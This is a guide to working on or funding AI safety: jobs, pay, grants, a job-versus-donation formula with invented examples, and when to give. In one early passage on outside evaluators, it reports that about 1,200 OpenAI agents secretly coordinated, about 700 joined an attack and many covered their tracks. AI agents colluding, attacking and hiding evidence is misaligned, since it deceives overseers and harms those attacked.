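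The public record probably misrepresents how much influence safety staff have. A researcher who quietly persuades a manager to delay a release may never be able to talk about it, while someone who resigns can attract worldwide attention. Companies also have good reason to publicise sacrifices they make for safety. The events of 2026 suggest that staff can add to pressure on a company but cannot count on stopping something its leaders think it needs to compete.

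### Government institutes and outside evaluators

People who want to study advanced models without working for the companies that build them can join an evaluator or a government institute. In the Hugging Face investigation, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had secretly coordinated, about 700 had joined the attack and many had tried to cover their tracks. Without these outside researchers, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

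Outside investigators still need the company's help. METR worked with Korbak, who later lost his job at OpenAI. OpenAI says it remains committed to letting outside assessors work inside the company and is finalising contracts with them. Assessors who can see the newest models and publish what they find will have one of the main advantages of a company job without depending on the company for their salary. But if the company can restrict what they see or end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings, they could, like its own staff, lend it credibility without having much power.

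The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation offer research and policy jobs. Their staff can learn how governments work while helping officials understand the technology. The UK institute may also need experienced people after losing some to Resolution.

Moving from a company to one of these bodies can be useful because the person knows how the company works and what questions to ask. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators may worry about former employees who still own the company's shares. Someone planning this move should find out early when they could sell their shares.

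### What the jobs pay

Published figures do not allow a reliable comparison of the same job at a company, a nonprofit and a government institute. 80,000 Hours says companies pay very well and governments cannot match them, but gives no amounts. Nonprofit pay varies widely. One American research manager job was advertised at $100,000 to $145,000, while METR's maximum is $503,000. Nonprofits may close some of the gap with companies if they use Coefficient Giving's larger grants to raise salaries.

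Shares make company pay especially hard to compare with a nonprofit's fixed salary. An award of Anthropic shares worth $300,000 at the flotation price would have been worth about $267,000 six days later and $455,000 on 4 December. An employee who has to wait several years to receive shares cannot know what they will be worth by then.

Higher pay can also fund other people's work. Someone who earns $200,000 a year more after tax at a company than they would at a nonprofit could donate the difference and fund one $200,000 post. That makes up for their absence only if the nonprofit can find someone as good to fill it. The donation would be a poor substitute at METR, which is short of people rather than money. It could do much more for a small lobbying group that already has a good candidate but cannot afford the salary.

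## How an individual can choose

Someone who could either work on AI safety or pay another person to do it has to compare two very different things. A rough way to do this is to measure both in the same unit, such as the good that one dollar does at a small research group that can use it well. Two formulas then cover most decisions:

- The value of taking a job is the good a person's work would do, minus the good the employer's second choice would do, minus the good the person gives up elsewhere.
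- The value of a gift is its size multiplied by what the recipient's next dollar achieves.

The good given up elsewhere includes any donations the person could no longer afford on a lower salary. The job formula leaves out what the employer's second-choice candidate does instead. If that candidate does useful work at another safety group, taking the job does more good than the formula implies.

If the employer would otherwise leave the post empty, it would keep the salary and could spend it on something else. The good it would do with that money then replaces the second-choice candidate's contribution in the formula.

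### A worked example

Suppose a software engineer can donate $50,000 a year from her present salary to a small research group. A safety nonprofit offers her a job that pays too little for her to donate anything. She thinks her work there would do as much good each year as $300,000 in donations to the group, and that the nonprofit's second-choice candidate would do as much as $240,000. By her estimates, taking the job would add the equivalent of $60,000 a year in donations but lose the $50,000 she would have given, for a net gain of $10,000 a year.

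The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Good her work adds | Good her donation would do | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | $50,000 | The job, by $10,000 |
| The second choice would do $270,000 of good | $30,000 | $50,000 | Donating, by $20,000 |
| She finds a group whose next dollar does twice as much | $60,000 | $100,000 | Donating, by $40,000 |
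| She would give to a rich group whose next dollar does a fifth as much | $60,000 | $10,000 | The job, by $50,000 |
| The employer would leave the post empty and get $75,000 of good from the salary it saved | $225,000 | $50,000 | The job, by $175,000 |

With the original donation, keeping her job becomes the better option if the employer's second choice would do more than $250,000 of good, or five-sixths of what she would do. Nobody can estimate the value of another person's work that precisely, but she can ask the employer whether it would rather have her or its second choice plus $50,000 a year. If it would prefer the money, she should probably keep her job and donate. She should also ask the research group what it would do with $50,000 that it cannot do now. Both have reasons to flatter her, so she should give more weight to specific details than to enthusiasm.

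An advantage of $10,000 a year does not justify much disruption. If she resigned first and spent six months applying, she would lose $25,000 of donations and need two and a half years in the new job to make up for them. She can avoid that loss by applying while still employed. If the post were at an AI company, she would also need to subtract any harm from speeding up AI development.

Jeff Kaufman faced a similar choice. Until mid-2022 he worked at a big technology company so he could donate as much as possible, then moved to a nonprofit, where he is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. In *donating 80 while it still counts*, he writes that his household now gives away a larger share of a smaller income. He thinks the move was well worth it, though he is judging his own decision.

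### Courses, fellowships and job boards

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders, who recommended BlueDot's courses most often as preparation for a job. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, came next, followed by MATS, GovAI's fellowships, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. The survey was about getting hired, so the order does not show which programme teaches the most.

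A course is usually the easiest way to start, because people can take one without leaving a job or moving. Fellowships have fixed intakes, so someone who begins looking in December 2026 will mostly be applying for later rounds. GovAI stopped accepting applications for summer 2027 on 22 November 2026, and the MATS winter programme starts in January 2027. Schmidt Sciences offers up to three fellow-in-residence places in 2027, at $160,000 each, and AI alignment is one of its priority subjects. Applications that arrive by 15 December 2026 get priority.

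When 80,000 Hours published the survey, its job board listed more than 300 AI safety jobs. The advertisements show what employers ask for, so they are worth reading before choosing a course. 80,000 Hours also lists events, which matter most in Washington, where many policy jobs depend on knowing people.

### Grants for individuals

Several funders will pay a person to learn, try out a project or change careers. All of them accept applications at any time. The terms below come from BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, *Career Transition Grants* and *Grants*, and for the other funders from a list that Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026.

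| Grant | Amount | Time to a decision | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Learning, small projects, events and travel |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | A full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity |
| BlueDot Media Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | Journalists, writers and other creators |
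| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, but slower at present | Individuals and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days, as a target | People at any career stage, in any country |
| Halcyon Futures career transition grants | Up to $500,000 | Not published | Career changers, who apply by email |

A Rapid Grant is a good way to fund an inexpensive test of whether someone likes the work. The application takes about 15 minutes, and the money can cover living costs as well as computing power. BlueDot has awarded 1,362 of these grants, totalling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each, so most people can expect far less than the maximum. BlueDot is more likely to fund people who have taken or taught its courses or are active in the field.

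Career Transition Grants are much larger, averaging about $63,000, and have much stricter conditions. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already done relevant work, such as research, writing or something comparable in another field. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, so they cannot keep even a part-time job. They also send BlueDot weekly updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's degree or doctorate.

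BlueDot cannot send either kind of grant to people living in 23 countries, including India and China, the world's two most populous.

Applicants to the GTR fund need to submit a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. According to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026), the €50 million is for nonprofit work and will last three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year. Support can range from a first payment for research or computing power to several years of help with building an organisation. Company founders can approach Beckers's family office instead.

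EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, points out that people who can't get money quickly may choose a doctorate or a more secure job. It also asked applicants to be patient during the new fund's first months. Applicants who need an answer by a particular date are better off telling the fund and also applying elsewhere.

### How the method applies to four people

The people below are invented, and the time limits are only suggestions. It helps to write a limit down before starting, because someone who has spent a year applying may find it hard to stop.

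**A student** in the last year of a computer science degree can donate very little, so the choice is mostly between ways of learning. Taking a fellowship place would do little good immediately, because a programme with hundreds of applicants could probably find someone nearly as able. The student should therefore aim to become harder to replace.

A BlueDot course is a sensible first step for a student. They could then test their fit by spending a month of evenings repeating a published experiment with one part changed, and posting the result. Two experienced researchers may be willing to criticise it. If the student enjoys working out why the experiment failed, that is evidence of fit that they wouldn't get from a rejection letter.

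If a year of applications brings the student no interviews, and no researcher encourages them to continue, they should take an ordinary job that teaches useful skills and look again after two years. They should not leave university early for a short fellowship, since some government posts require a degree.

A security engineer with ten years' experience probably does not need a fellowship. Over three years, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 231 posts that called for both information security and software engineering, and 192 that called for both information security and research, though some posts may be counted in both figures. The engineer can start by applying for two or three such jobs and asking each employer whether it would otherwise leave the post empty.

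A short paid contract would be a good test. For example, the engineer could spend two weeks checking how a small research group controls access to its models, if their employer allows outside work. The engineer would learn whether they like protecting systems that researchers keep changing, and the group would see how the engineer works.

If every employer has an equally good second-choice candidate after six months, the engineer should stay in their current job and donate. The same applies if the only offers come from AI companies they do not want to help. A Career Transition Grant makes little sense for the engineer, because they would have to give up their salary to prepare for jobs they can apply for now.

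A civil servant in a European ministry who is helping to write rules for AI could do more good by staying than by moving to a think tank, even one that is keen to hire her. If she works on fisheries instead, her experience of how a ministry makes decisions might be far more useful in AI policy.

She should first ask for a transfer or secondment to a team that works on AI. To test her interest, she could take an evening course and write three pages on a question her colleagues face, such as what a safety test can prove. If they use it, that is better evidence than a course teacher's praise. She has to check the rules on outside activities before publishing anything.

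If her managers refuse a transfer and a few outside applications fail within a year, she can stop looking and stay in touch with her contacts. She should hesitate to resign from a permanent post for a one-year contract. Unpaid leave with a right to return would let her try the work at much lower risk.

**An experienced operations manager** has skills that growing organisations struggle to find. The job board had 153 posts that combined operations with management, 73 of them in leadership. In October 2026, BlueDot planned to grow from 20 people to about 50 within a year. It also advertised on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* for someone to lead its Career Transition Grants in San Francisco.

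The manager could begin by asking a few organisations which problem takes up most of their leaders' time, then offering to fix it on a two-month contract. Running a hiring round would be a good choice because it requires judgement about people as well as organisational skill. At the end, the manager should ask the leaders whether they would trust him or her to make the same decisions alone.

Suppose three employers reject the manager in the final round. If all three mention a lack of knowledge about AI, it would be reasonable to take a course and try once more. If they give unrelated reasons, or nine months pass without an offer, the manager should probably stay in their current field. A capable manager can still help a safety charity as a trustee.

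### Who takes small gifts

Donors with a few thousand dollars have fewer choices than large donors, but some funds and many charities, including MIRI, welcome them. Manifund lists these ways to give through an intermediary:

| Intermediary | What it asks of donors |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Takes gifts of any size |
| Manifund | Donors choose a project or a regrantor; its bulletin gives no minimum |
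| Lightcone Commons | No strict minimum, but a real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the next round |
| Longview's private funds | More than $100,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $250,000 a year |
| Longview's advice on giving | At least $1 million a year |
| Macroscopic's advice on giving | More than $1 million |

Astralis takes gifts only from donors who meet its policy. The GTR fund has no donation page but invites other funders to get in touch.

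A small donor therefore has to decide whether to pick a project or let a fund choose. EA Funds argues that most people should use a fund. Its staff hear about small projects that outsiders never see, can compare thousands of applications and spread the cost of checking them. Donors who search alone tend to find groups with good publicity, which are often the ones that least need more money. EA Funds accepts that a well-informed donor with good contacts can sometimes do better.

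That argument applies to funds in general, and the Transformative AI Fund has not yet shown how well it chooses grants. It promised a first report on its grants before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's page *Transformative AI Fund* states that the pledge organisation has not evaluated the fund, which has a different team from its predecessor. A cautious donor could wait for the report. Donors in Britain and the Netherlands can get tax relief by giving through Giving What We Can, according to the fund's other donation page, also titled *Transformative AI Fund*.

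A donor who knows a capable person with a promising plan may not need to go through a fund. A direct gift of $5,000 could pay for computing power that the person would otherwise spend weeks trying to get. The donor should first check whether BlueDot would pay for it within a few days, because then the gift would mostly save BlueDot money. Donors who want to support lobbying need a different option.

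### Whether to give before the new money arrives

Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that people should donate sooner because Anthropic's employees might soon give billions to the same causes. In his example, a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years.

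| | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Split the gift | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

Giving the second $100,000 this year would raise the charity's income by 9 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year would add only 1 per cent. If the same percentage increase always does the same amount of good, giving the money now does about nine times as much good as waiting until next year.

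Kaufman thought the best early gifts would help organisations prepare to use more money later, since organisations need time to grow. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and wanted to avoid repeating that.

He recognised that Anthropic could fail, take years to sell shares to the public or have employees who preferred other charities. These doubts reduce the advantage of giving early a great deal. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that next year's income from other donors rises to $10 million, and otherwise it stays at $1 million:

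1. If the new money comes, the second $100,000 raises next year's income by 1 per cent.
2. If it does not, the second $100,000 raises next year's income from $1 million to $1.1 million, or by 10 per cent.
3. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 7.75 per cent.
4. Giving this year still raises income by 9.1 per cent, so it does about 17 per cent more good rather than nine times as much.

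In this example, giving early is better if the new money has more than about a one-in-ten chance of arriving. A donor who expects to learn something important by waiting, or to earn a good return on savings, would need a higher chance to justify giving early. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher William MacAskill also raises the opposite possibility, that someone with an unusually good opportunity might borrow to give more now. For most people, that would mean taking a serious personal risk based on an uncertain estimate.

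Events have partly supported Kaufman. At the time he wrote, traders on a prediction market expected Anthropic to go public around June 2027, but it did so seven months earlier. A gift to MIRI in December 2025, when he was writing, probably helped more than one in late 2026 would, because MIRI has since filled its reserves. But the money came from two large gifts, not from a rush of donations by Anthropic employees.

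The best argument against giving early now is that large funders, including Coefficient, have already done so, and they can move far more money between years than an individual can. If a research group already has several years of funding, another gift this December will probably sit in its account, as would one made next December.

The case for giving early is stronger for new organisations. EA Funds cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for building them, so donors should look for a particular project that would otherwise start late or not at all. Donors have much less reason to hurry with groups that Anthropic employees are unlikely to support, such as those campaigning to halt AI development, because these groups may need money just as much in two years.

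### Part-time and volunteer work

Many people can contribute without changing jobs, by teaching a BlueDot course, organising a local meeting, answering a government consultation or translating research into another language. A Rapid Grant can pay for a meeting or somebody's time, but not for party-political campaigning. Some of this work shows people whether they would enjoy doing more of it.

Volunteers take up staff time at the organisations they help. Suppose a volunteer offers five hours a week but needs two hours of a senior researcher's time. If an hour of the researcher's work is worth three of the volunteer's, the organisation loses more than it gains. The same volunteer could be very useful on a task that needs little guidance, such as fixing the accounts or testing a website for security weaknesses.

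An offer to complete one specific task, such as "I can check your employment contracts by Friday", is better than an offer of general help because it is easier to accept. Working three hours a week for a year may also be more useful than a burst of full-time work, because the organisation does not have to train someone new each month.

Someone who works on alignment part-time alongside a demanding job may struggle to keep up with research that changes every month, and their employer may own or restrict what they produce in their spare time. But if the arrangement fails, they can stop without losing their income.

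### What appeals for talent leave out

Appeals for talent usually come from funders, employers and training programmes, which gain if one more excellent person applies. Most of the time lost to unsuccessful applications is the applicants' own. Ten applications as long as the 22-hour one to MATS would take five and a half working weeks.

Rejection can also wear people down, especially when the same organisations say they urgently need staff. The odds are poor even for small grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, received more than 100 applications in its first round and funded eight. Setting a limit on applications helps people avoid treating each rejection as a reason to work harder on the next application.

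Moving abroad adds other difficulties. Berkeley, San Francisco and London are expensive, and a partner may have to give up a job or may not be allowed to work. Someone who loses a job on an H-1B, a common American work visa, normally has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A three-month fellowship can therefore be a much bigger risk for a parent moving from abroad than for a local graduate.

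Citizenship can rule someone out of a government job, so people should check nationality and security clearance requirements before spending a year preparing for one. Private funding has restrictions too. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, for example, accepts applicants only in the United States and Britain, and pays their institution rather than the individual.

Grants provide less security than a normal job. BlueDot treats a Career Transition Grant as support for the recipient's own plans, not as employment, so recipients have to handle their own tax and insurance. Funding decisions can also come late. Schmidt Sciences planned to announce decisions on two calls for research in summer 2026, but it had named no winners by 1 November.

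A job at a well-funded nonprofit can also disappear if the donors leave, as many people learned when FTX collapsed. Applicants can ask how long the organisation's reserves would last after its planned hiring, since a larger staff would use them up faster.

A person can usually return to software engineering after a year away, but may not get back a permanent government post, a place on a doctoral programme or the right to live in a country. Before giving up any of these three, they should have a signed contract, savings to cover at least six months and a realistic idea of what they would do if the money stopped.
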